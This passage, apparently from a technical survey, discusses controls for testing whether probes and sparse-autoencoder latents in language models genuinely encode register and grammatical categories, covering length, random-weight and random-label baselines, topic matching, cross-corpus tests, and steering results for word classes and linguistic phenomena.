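| Control | If the score holds up, the cause isn't just | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Length baseline | Long or short texts | Vocabulary, topic, formatting, source |
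| Word-count baseline | Vocabulary | Formatting, source |
| Model with random weights | Information that any network passes on from its input | Topic or source, if training made them easier to detect |
| Random label for each word type | A probe that memorizes words | Topic, formatting, source |
| Topic-matched texts | Topic | Formatting, source |
| Same word in two registers | Vocabulary | Topic, formatting, source |
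| Corpus collected by other people | Habits of one corpus | Confounds that both corpora share |

### Length and word counts

The simplest control is to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only crude measures of the text. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade essays by language learners and compared them with a model given only each essay's total length, average sentence length and average word length. This baseline reached about three-quarters of the probes' average score. A register probe that barely beats such a baseline is weak evidence about the language model. However, average word length counts towards Dimension 1, so this baseline captures some register information. A second baseline that uses only total length is therefore also useful.

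A word-count baseline is harder to beat. Sharoff and colleagues compared words with sequences of three grammatical tags, which contain no vocabulary. On the collection with the hurricane pages, the tag sequences reached 86% and single words 96%. Removing very common words such as *the* and *of* lowered the result for words by only half a point. For a register check, it makes sense to run one baseline on common grammatical words and another on everything else. If the second does as well as the probe, the probe may have learned only topic. A single latent also needs to be compared with single words, because its score is unimpressive if a word such as *thread* detects online discussions equally well.

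### Random weights and random labels

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can use those activations to tell texts apart. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on the activations of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and 84% on a version with random weights. Only the 10-point gap is evidence that training made a category easier to detect.

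Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. They kept parts of it at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. When individual latents were used to detect concepts such as sentiment, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Their description scores were also close, at 0.87 and 0.90. The mildest version was not very random, because it let each decoder direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Even so, anyone who searches an SAE for a register latent should repeat the search in one of these baselines. If the best latent there does almost as well, the success comes from searching many directions rather than from what the SAE learned.

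In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE may therefore lack a latent for a rare register, such as song lyrics, even if the model represents it.

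Random labels test the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word type a random grammatical tag and kept it fixed. *Coffee* might be an adverb wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help in learning such labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

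On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags, and the probe that used it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

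Critics have found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, which makes the control an unnaturally easy memory test. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random labels, although other tests in the same paper suggested that it was unusually selective. An activation usually identifies its word, so the random labels can be partly recovered from the activations, and a high control score isn't due only to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or complicated weights then gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high. Low selectivity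 is still a useful warning because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it means that researchers cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

Register labels apply to texts, so a control that assigns random labels to word types suits them badly. A better control uses the suspected confound to decide how labels are randomized. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer, which happens more often with activations from early positions than late ones. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC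 than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe that appears to detect register may be detecting topic or website instead. To check, a researcher can shuffle the register labels within each topic or website, such as among the news, opinion and comment threads on a newspaper's site, and retrain the probe. If the probe trained on the real labels does no better than the one trained on shuffled labels, it was probably detecting newspapers rather than register.

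### Matching texts for topic

Topic is the confound to suspect most. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) argues that SAEs are naturally understood as topic models, which describe each text as a mixture of subjects. If so, many latents that seem to track a register will actually track the subjects common in it.

The latent for online discussions in the previous section fired in 75% of discussions and 10% of other texts, a difference of 0.65. Suppose the researcher now pairs each of 200 discussions with another text on the same topic, such as a thread about a car's brakes with a repair manual or a review of that car.

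| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Other texts on the same topics | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The latent fires in 75% of the discussions, as before, but now also in 55% of the other texts. The difference is

$$\Delta = 0.75 - 0.55 = 0.20$$

More than two-thirds of the original difference has disappeared. The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.29, but "online discussions" is a poor description of a latent that fires in over half of the other texts. This problem would be easy to miss using $F_1$, which falls only from 0.70 to 0.65 because half of the new test set consists of discussions. A latent that fired in every text in that set would get 0.67.

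In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) measured the effect of topic on genre classifiers on a large scale. They trained a 25-topic model on British web pages, then used it to score texts in six genres. For each topic, they trained one classifier on the highest-scoring texts and another on the lowest-scoring texts, and tested both on other high-scoring texts. With 1,000 training texts per genre, training on the low-scoring texts instead of the high-scoring ones lowered average $F_1$ from 94.9 to 78.8 for RoBERTa and from 85.1 to 68.8 for BERT. With 30 texts per genre, it fell by 25 points for RoBERTa and 30 for BERT.

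Even the score of 78.8 may overstate genre detection, because each genre came from a single source, such as Amazon for reviews and Stack Exchange for instructions. Roussinov and Sharoff reduced the differences between sources by removing numbers and punctuation and using a random 1,000-character window from each text, but they couldn't remove every difference, such as the writing habits of Amazon's reviewers.

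Larger models also rely on topic when they classify genre. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, gave GPT-4o a few example texts and asked it to choose between two genres. It was right 90.4% of the time when the examples shared the test texts' topic and 68.8% when they didn't. Detailed instructions to use style and ignore topic raised the lower figure to 76.0%. A model that describes latents could similarly label one "formal writing" because its example passages are all about law.

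Matching texts by topic can remove part of the register difference that the researcher wants to measure. For example, one of the 25 topics has the keywords *bit*, *thing*, *lot* and *feel*, which look more like informal language than a subject. Matching on nouns and names, or having people check the pairs, is safer. Some texts also have no match. In the genre corpus, texts about law were mostly news, so a matched test can't include much legal discussion, and its result applies only to topics that occur in both groups.

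Formatting needs similar treatment, because forum pages are full of usernames, dates and quoted replies. Research on whether models can tell a test from ordinary use has faced the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) moved prompts into other formats and found that probes for this ability mostly followed the layout of benchmark questions. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes follow-up evidence that training on pairs that separate format from context recovers a genuine signal. A register researcher could put news reports into forum layout and discussions into plain paragraphs, then train on all four combinations of register and layout.

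### The same word in two registers

Academic prose uses *the* more than conversation does. A latent that fires on a fixed share of all uses of *the* will therefore have a higher rate in academic prose, even if it ignores everything around the word. To separate the two effects, let $s_{wA}$ be how often word $w$ occurs per 1,000 words in register $A$, and $r_{wA}$ the share of those occurrences on which the latent fires. The difference between the latent's rates in registers $A$ and $B$ is exactly

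$$q_A - q_B = \sum_w (s_{wA}-s_{wB})\,\frac{r_{wA}+r_{wB}}{2} \;+\; \sum_w \frac{s_{wA}+s_{wB}}{2}\,(r_{wA}-r_{wB})$$

The first sum is the effect of vocabulary. The second is the effect of context, because it compares the same word in two registers. Suppose a latent fires only on *the*. In academic prose the word occurs 60 times per 1,000 words and the latent fires on 30% of them, while in conversation it occurs 30 times and the latent fires on 10%. The latent therefore fires 18 times per 1,000 words in academic prose and 3 times in conversation, a difference of 15. Vocabulary accounts for 6 of this (the difference in word frequency times the average firing share, 30 × 0.2), and context accounts for 9 (the average word frequency times the difference in firing share, 45 × 0.2). A word that occurs in only one register has no second firing share to compare, so its whole contribution is counted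 as vocabulary.

Heap and colleagues used a quicker measure of how much a latent depends on particular tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of latent $i$'s total activation that falls on token $v$, its entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 bits if it fires on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is divided equally among eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but in models with random weights it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. A latent can therefore have low entropy even if the model has learned nothing about context.

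A more direct test is to insert the words that most activate a latent into a different kind of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took latents that seemed to represent reasoning, 100 at a time, and inserted their most activating tokens into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents at least weakly, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The equivalent for a latent described as "academic prose" would be to insert *moreover* and *hypothesis* into a chat about dinner.

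A latent that fails this test can still be useful for register analysis. One that fires on *I* and *you* wherever they appear is a good measure of a linguistic feature, even if its description is wrong.

### Testing on a corpus from other people

Controls within one corpus can't remove the effects of its compilers' habits, such as where they looked for texts and how they labelled them. The two 2026 studies below tested probes on other people's corpora. Both are relevant to checks that use one corpus, although neither involved detecting register.

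Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan collected 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages, with labels for the writer's proficiency from beginner to advanced. They ran the essays through seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, and trained five kinds of probe on the activations. In one test, the training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora. In the other, they left out each corpus in turn and tested on it. The score was quadratic weighted kappa,

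$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays at level $i$ that the probe placed at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Large mistakes cost more than small ones.

| | Same corpora | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Length baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

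The probes lost about a third of their score and more than two-thirds of their advantage over the baseline. The best layer and type of probe also became unstable. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the corpora, such as topic and language. However, the test was severe. Five of the nine corpora were the only ones in their language, so leaving out any of those five also removed its language. The corpora also assigned levels differently. One used the average of several raters' scores and another used the course each student was taking, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be disagreements between labels.

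Held-out pages of CORE are an easier test for a register probe than a different corpus. If the probe scores well on them, the next step is to try it on a corpus such as ICE, which also contains news reports, and to report its advantage over a length baseline on both corpora. A failure on the second corpus would be much easier to interpret if both corpora were in the same language and defined the chosen registers similarly.

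Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed one thing at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every pair in four registers: textbook prose, plain language for patients, clinical notes and casual internet English. They then trained probes on activations from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the textbook versions, to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes' average AUROC on new textbook-style questions was 0.775, compared with 0.488 for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

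| Change from the training texts | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.031 |
| Other registers | 0.095 |
| Another exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

The probes largely still worked when the register changed, but they failed badly on MedMCQA, one of the new corpora. Question format doesn't explain the failure, because rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format left the score at 0.56. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. The gap between the drops from changing register and changing corpus is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers chose layers differently in the two cases. For each register, they reported the layer that did best on that register's test questions, but for new corpora they kept the layer that did best on MedQA.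 Other rules for choosing the layer gave register drops of up to 0.160, more than the drop on MMLU-medical.

A register check therefore needs a second corpus, even if topic is controlled within the first. The medical probes worked on new specialties, which is a change of topic, but still failed on MedMCQA. The study also offers a very good way to match topic, since four versions of one question have almost exactly the same topic. A latent for clinical notes should fire on only one of them. Because the versions reflect how Claude writes each register, the latent should also pass on human texts. The medical probes reached 0.68 and 0.70 on 84 real patients' questions in the two largest models, but only 0.54 and 0.61 in the two smallest.

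### Information that the model may not use

Suppose a probe passes every control. A sceptic can still object that the model may not use the information the probe has found. The objection has a mathematical basis. A model computes its activations $X$ from the text $T$, so they can't contain more information about the register $R$ than the text does:

$$I(R;X) \le I(R;T)$$

If the activations preserve the whole text, they contain everything that anyone could work out from it. Hewitt and Liang note that a powerful enough probe with enough data could then learn any task. So it isn't surprising in itself that a probe can recover register, but if a simple probe can do it, that is evidence that the information is easy to extract.

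Language models are likely to carry unused information because of how they are built. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. Information that enters with the words can therefore remain in the total even if no later layer uses it. In an extreme case, probes on the activations of the random version of Pythia-1B were 84% accurate, even though the model's predictions are essentially random and it therefore does nothing useful with any category.

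The trained model's extra 10 points are a partial answer to the sceptic. Training rewards only better predictions, so if it makes a category much easier to extract, the category was probably useful for prediction or closely tied to something that was. Controls strengthen this argument by narrowing down what training made easier to extract. If the trained model's advantage over one with random weights disappears on topic-matched texts, topic was probably the useful property.

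Controls of this kind can't show whether a model uses a feature. Imagine two models that are identical up to layer 10. The later layers of one use the direction that separates conversation from academic prose, while the later layers of the other ignore it. Every probe, baseline and matched test at layer 10 gives the same result for both models. Only an intervention, such as steering, could tell them apart. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, accordingly treats interventions as a separate kind of evidence from probing.

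## Results for grammatical categories

A dimension score adds up the rates of items such as nouns, pronouns and past-tense verbs, so it makes sense to test whether latents match these items before testing whether they track whole registers. Word classes are the easiest to test because every word in GUM has a label. So far, each word class corresponds to a group of latents, often dozens, and these groups also fire on many words from other classes.

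### Seventeen word classes and 498 latents

Bondielli and colleagues ran GUM through Llama-3-8B and recorded its activations at layer 30, close to the output. They used a published SAE with 131,072 latents, of which 130,246 fired at least once on the corpus. For each of the 17 tags, they trained a linear probe on the latents to distinguish words with that tag from all others. Most of the probes did well, so most of the tags can be recovered from the latents.

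But the probes used many latents: the noun probe had nonzero weights on 10,043 of them, despite a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The researchers therefore looked for the smallest group of top-ranked latents that covered 95% of each tag's words. The table gives the group sizes for 12 of the tags, calculated from percentages in the paper's appendix, along with each tag's distinctiveness on held-out text (1 means only the right group fires).

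| Word class | Examples | Latents in group | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions | *and*, *but* | 4 | 0.26 |
| Determiners | *the*, *this* | 11 | 0.35 |
| Adpositions (mostly prepositions) | *of*, *in* | 16 | 0.35 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | *because*, *if* | 17 | 0.22 |
| Pronouns | *I*, *it* | 20 | 0.23 |
| Auxiliaries | *was*, *can* | 28 | 0.30 |
| Nouns | *coffee*, *sleep* | 34 | 0.34 |
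| Interjections | *oh*, *well* | 38 | 0.09 |
| Verbs | *drink*, *sleep* | 52 | 0.30 |
| Proper nouns | *Lisbon*, *Maria* | 60 | 0.27 |
| Adverbs | *late*, *still* | 72 | 0.22 |
| Adjectives | *early*, *good* | 81 | 0.31 |

Together, the groups for the 17 tags contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. No single latent covers any tag. A classifier that used only these 498 latents chose the right tag for 87% of words. With 498 random latents, accuracy was 24%, but this is a weak baseline because most latents fire on very few words. The number 498 depends on the 95% target. With a lower target, about a third as many latents came within roughly five points of the same performance.

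The mean distinctiveness of 0.27 is well above the chance level of 0.06, but far below 1. It can be this low even though only 12% of the latents belong to more than one group, because two groups can fire on the same words without sharing a latent. Some of the overlap comes from words with two uses, such as *drink*, which can be a noun or a verb, and *after*, which can introduce a noun or a clause. The labels may also contribute, since the interjection tag covers words as different as *like*, *well* and *God*.

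*Feature Hedging* (2025) suggests another reason to expect groups. It predicts that categories as broad as parts of speech will be affected most by specific latents firing in place of general ones, because most other concepts fall under these categories.

Bondielli and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15, where the groups contained 530 and 501 latents. Mean distinctiveness was 0.15 at layer 2 and 0.32 at layer 15, although they describe it as stable across layers. The sizes of individual groups also changed a lot, so a group's size at one layer is a poor predictor of its size at another. The adposition group shrank from 71 latents at layer 2 to 16 at layer 30, while the proper noun group grew from 22 to 60.

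### A test on simple sentences

The researchers also tested the groups on short sentences they wrote themselves, such as *I see the dog*, *There is a dog* and *I walk*. They used 160 nouns and 20 verbs, varied the tense and the determiner, and added an adjective, an adverb or a full stop to some of the sentences. A tag counted as predicted for a word if any latent in the tag's group fired on that word. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision was 0.19.

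Since each word has only one correct tag, these figures imply how many groups fired on a typical word:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{0.94}{0.19} \approx 5$$

About five groups fired on each word, and four of them were wrong. In ordinary text from GUM, three or four fired in total.

The short sentences probably exaggerate the overlap, because some latents fire on the first word of a sentence whatever it is, and the first word is half of a sentence like *I walk*. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence that began with *I*, these latents fired on the number instead. Precision rose in every type of sentence as the researchers added words, as one would expect if the first word was part of the problem. The groups also responded to the right words. For example, adding *loyal* before *dog* activated more of the adjective latents.

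### Grammar or word forms?

A probe can get most tags right without any grammar, because most words nearly always have the same tag. Bondielli and colleagues ran several comparisons that help to test this explanation. (The paper's text and table give different macro $F_1$ scores for the SAE probe, so accuracy is the safer measure.)

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 88% |
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 88% |
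| Raw activations, layer 30 | 92% |
| SAE latents, random label for each word type | 54% |

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a token before the first layer. *Sleep* has the same embedding in *I need sleep* and *I sleep badly*, so a probe on embeddings can't use context. It still did as well overall as the probe on the SAE latents, although the two may have been right about different words. The probe on the raw activations made a third fewer errors, so the model seems to add useful information from context.

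Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 54% that word identity plays a minor role. The control shows that the probe didn't just memorize a label for each word, but a probe trained on embeddings doesn't have to memorize labels either. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on *tea* as a noun can also label *coffee* as a noun. It can do this from the usual category of *coffee*, without recognizing the word's role in a particular sentence. A better test would compare the latents with the embeddings only on words whose tag depends on context, such as *sleep*.

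Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes for inflection (changes of form such as plurals and past tenses) on the raw activations of 19 models, using GUM for English. Accuracy was between about 0.9 and 1.0 and exceeded the random-label control by 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for a word's dictionary form were also accurate in early layers, but hardly better than their control. Words such as *walked* and *dogs* show their inflection in their spelling, so an inflection probe can beat its control without using context.

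Word forms can also explain why closed classes, which rarely gain new words, look so compact. English has very few coordinating conjunctions, so four latents could cover 95% of them if one fired on *and*, another on *or* and another on *but*, even if no latent represented conjunctions in general. Bondielli and colleagues therefore interpret the group sizes mainly as a measure of how varied the words in each class are. In their test sentences, the determiner latents behaved almost identically whenever the determiner was *the*, and showed more structure only when the determiner varied.

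Latents for single tokens do exist. An earlier study of a small Italian model, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Partially Interpretable Features in Italian Small Language Models* (Bondielli, Passaro and Lenci, 2025), found that 22% of latents at layer 2 fired on only one token. At layers 8 and 14 the figure was about 3%, or roughly 2,000 latents, which is still far more than needed to cover every conjunction.

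By this reasoning, the 34 latents for nouns are better evidence of a general category than the 4 for conjunctions. GUM contains thousands of different nouns, so 34 latents can't cover 95% of their occurrences unless some latents fire on many different nouns. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides some support from latents that fire very often. In early layers, a word's tag predicted whether many of these latents fired, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English. Nouns and a broad category of meaningful words were good predictors, and verbs were weaker ones.

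A researcher can test whether latents generalize across a closed class by leaving out some of its words when choosing the latents. For example, they could choose conjunction latents using only *and* and *or*, then check whether the same latents fire on *but* and *nor*.

### LinguaLens and constructed sentence pairs

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) report much closer matches between latents and linguistic categories, but they used a very different test. They chose 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from past tense to politeness. For each one, they built 50 pairs of sentences in which only one sentence contains the phenomenon and the two are otherwise as similar as possible. For the passive, for example, they might replace *is eaten* with *eats*. People wrote the first five pairs, language models expanded the set to 50, and people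 edited the results.

The researchers then ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE at each of its 32 layers. Let $Z^+$ be 1 if a latent is on in the sentence with the phenomenon and 0 if it is off, and let $Z^-$ be the same for the other sentence in the pair. Each latent gets two scores, called the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity:

$$PS = P(Z^+=1 \mid Z^-=0), \qquad PN = P(Z^-=0 \mid Z^+=1)$$

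The first is how often adding the phenomenon turns the latent on, and the second is how often removing it turns the latent off. Their harmonic mean is the feature representation confidence:

$$FRC = \frac{2\cdot PS\cdot PN}{PS+PN}$$

Suppose a latent is on in 40 of 50 passive sentences and off in the active versions of 30 of those 40. PN is then 30/40. The latent is off in 40 of the 50 active sentences, and it is on in the passive versions of 30 of those, so PS is also 30/40 and the FRC is 0.75.

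Jing and colleagues ranked the latents by FRC and had GPT-4o inspect the top ten for each phenomenon. The average FRC of the English latents they selected ranged from 0.75 for morphology (word forms) to 0.82 for syntax. Three linguists checked 290 of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with 96% of them. However, Jing and colleagues chose and scored the latents on the same pairs, so the FRC scores are probably too high.

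The pairs are also a much easier test than natural text. Changing *is eaten* to *eats* removes the word *is*, so a latent that fires on *is* would get a high FRC for the passive. In ordinary text, it would also fire on *is tall*, which is not passive. Half the sentences in the test contain the phenomenon, so precision would fall in a corpus where it is rarer.

Jing and colleagues ran a stricter test on three phenomena. Their past-tense latent fired in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the 320 sentences used to test the endings *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* and *-ness*. This is good evidence that it doesn't respond to endings in general. A harder test would include words that look like past tenses but aren't, such as *walked* in *the dog was walked*.

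The results don't contradict the Pisa study. Jing and colleagues looked for individual latents that respond to a specific change, while Bondielli and colleagues looked for groups that cover nearly every word in a class. A latent can do very well on the first test and still miss many examples in a corpus.

### What happens when researchers change the latents

Bondielli and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses its word-class latents, but Jing and colleagues intervened on latents directly. They set a latent to 10 to strengthen a phenomenon or to 0 to remove it, then asked GPT-4o whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent in the model's output. They also made the same changes to random latents from the same layer. The table shows the percentage of trials in which GPT-4o reported the intended change.

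| Phenomenon | Set to 10 | Random latents set to 10 | Set to 0 | Random latents set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verbs | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Cause and effect | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Their summary score compares each result with that for random latents. For the past tense, strengthening the latents achieved (12 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 8.3%, of the possible improvement over the random rate. For removal, the share of successes above the random rate was (48 − 44)/48, also 8.3%. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 8.3 for the past tense and 46.9 for politeness. Jing and colleagues see clear causal effects for every phenomenon, but removing the latents had little more effect than removing random ones, except for politeness. They suggest that other latents compensate, which would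 fit the finding that categories correspond to groups of latents.

The value a latent is set to also matters. The past-tense latent, at layer 8, was set to 10, nearly 30 times the average peak of 0.35 for the English morphology latents in that layer. The resulting text had more past-tense forms but was incoherent. A researcher who steers a latent for register should therefore keep its value within the range that occurs in ordinary text. The researcher should also count linguistic features in the output with a tagger instead of asking a model to judge them.

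Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, applied stricter criteria to a related question. They looked for latents that detect ungrammatical sentences, using BLiMP, a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differ by one word. Removing such latents should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical ones almost unchanged, and have a clearly larger effect on the ungrammatical ones. Across six models and 13 grammatical phenomena, only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all three criteria with statistically significant effects. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 latents raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average, which alone would have made the latents look like error detectors, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by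 0.23.

A latent can also match a category without affecting the output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studied pairs like *the man that the dog bites* and *the men that the dog bites* in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Several latents marked plural nouns, one of them mainly plurals for people and animals. Swapping latents' values between singular and plural sentences sometimes changed whether the model gave *is* or *are* the higher probability, but some latents that marked plurals had no effect on the verb.

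One latent was misleading in the opposite way. Raising its value strongly favoured plural verbs, but when the model ran normally, its value depended on the number of the wrong noun (*dog* in the examples above), so it couldn't explain how the model makes the main verb agree. Solinsky and Pakhomov recommend checking that a latent takes clearly different values in the relevant sentences without any intervention.

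They also found that latents for singular nouns had less effect than those for plurals, and suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. They report similar results for two larger models. If they are right about the default, it is a mistake to look for a latent for every value of a grammatical category, because the model may not mark some values.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested number, gender, tense and other categories using treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences) in 23 languages. They trained probes to detect whether a sentence contained a category, then found the 32 latents that influenced each probe most. Many of these were the same across languages, and one was in the top 32 for all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Different categories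 shared 13.9% of their top latents on average, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%, probably because many pronouns and adjectives mark both. Removing the latents shared between languages brought the probes close to chance. This shows only what the probes relied on, not how the model behaves, but steering these latents also changed the model's translations.

### Which of the 67 linguistic features could match?

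These results suggest what to expect for Biber's 67 linguistic features. The free program pseudobibeR counts these features, and its source file *R/parse_functions.R* shows how much information each one requires. About two dozen can be counted with little more than word lists, while others depend on tags, neighbouring words or the grammatical structure of the sentence.

| What identifies the feature | Examples | Prospect of a match |
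|---|---|---|
| A list of words | First-person pronouns, *because*, modal verbs, hedges, amplifiers | Good, even if each latent responds to only one word |
| A tag or word ending | Nouns, adverbs, past tense, nominalizations | Good for a group, doubtful for one latent |
| Nearby words | Attributive adjectives, WH-questions, *that* after a verb | Possible, but the latent may fire on a later word |
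| Sentence structure | Passives, relative clauses, participial clauses | Uncertain |
| The whole text | Type/token ratio, average word length | None for a latent on a single word |

The Pisa classifier's results support the difference between the first two rows and the fourth. Its precision was 0.95 for pronouns and 0.92 for nouns, but only 0.66 for subordinating conjunctions, which introduce many of the clauses that Biber counts. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also found that probes recover some grammatical relations between words much better than others. Relations that linguists consider similar showed similar patterns as the words got farther apart. A result for passives is therefore weak evidence about relative clauses.

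Some features depend on later words, which a left-to-right model has not yet read. In *the dog that bit me*, the dog is the subject of *bit*, and in *the dog that I saw*, it is the object of *saw*. Biber counts these as different features, and pseudobibeR marks both on the word *that*. But the model has read the same words up to that point, so its activations on *that* are identical, and a latent can distinguish the two features only once the model reads *bit* or *I*. Similarly, an omitted *that* leaves no word for a latent to fire on. For these features, a researcher should check whether the latent fires anywhere in the clause, rather than on the word the tagger marked.

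The reference is also weakest for these features. The pseudobibeR code counts a passive as having a *by*-phrase if *by* appears two or three words after the auxiliary, so it counts *the work was finished by noon*, where *by noon* gives the time rather than who finished the work. It also counts every *which* after a punctuation mark as referring to a whole sentence, even in *the coffee, which was cold*. A latent that handles these examples correctly would seem to make errors. R Documentation's *Biber's (1988) register features for the British National Corpus* leaves out omitted *that* and the coordination of independent clauses because the software couldn't identify them accurately enough. The pseudobibeR page on CRAN, an archive of software for the R language, warns that irregular spelling and punctuation, which are common in informal writing, will probably make the counts unreliable.

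A group of latents for a linguistic feature should therefore be tested in each register separately, because good precision and recall averaged across registers could hide errors in one of them. Suppose a plural latent fires on *men* and *dogs* but rarely on *acids*, like the one Solinsky and Pakhomov found for people and animals. A count based on this latent would include most of the plurals in a novel but miss most of those in a chemistry paper, so the two registers would seem to differ more than they do.

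The dimensions also differ in how much grammar measuring them requires. Word lists can identify most of the features at the involved end of Dimension 1, such as contractions and hedges. Latents for individual words could therefore reproduce much of the score, so a high correlation with Dimension 1 would be poor evidence that a model represents grammar. Dimension 2 is a slightly harder test because it includes past-tense verbs and perfect aspect, which require distinguishing *she walked* from *she had walked*.

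## Results for whole registers and dialects

No published study appears to have scored latents directly against Biber's dimensions. Among the closest studies, Pedashenko and colleagues combined latents, steering and separate grammatical measures, but did so to explain intrinsic dimension. Milička and colleagues applied Biber's dimensions to text that models wrote, but did not examine the models' internals.

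*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steered latents in two model families, using categories from literary craft. It found single latents that controlled defamiliarization (presenting familiar things as strange), but none that controlled free indirect discourse, in which the narrator's grammar carries a character's thoughts. The paper suggests that free indirect discourse depends more on structure than on particular words. Registers also consist of many grammatical choices, so single latents may fail to control them too.

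The evidence on whole registers is indirect. It comes from a probe for CORE's labels, a search for slang latents and some work on dialect. These studies examined the internals of models with at most 12 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

### Eight registers in Mistral-7B

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, contain the information in CORE's labels. They merged CORE's narrow categories into eight classes, ran the pages through the model and averaged each layer's activations over each page. They then trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the pages and tested them on the rest. They did the same with passages that a version of Mistral-7B had written.

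| | CORE | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | People | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Labels | Paid internet users | GPT-4 Turbo, with people removing mistakes |
| Unit | Whole page | Usually a paragraph |
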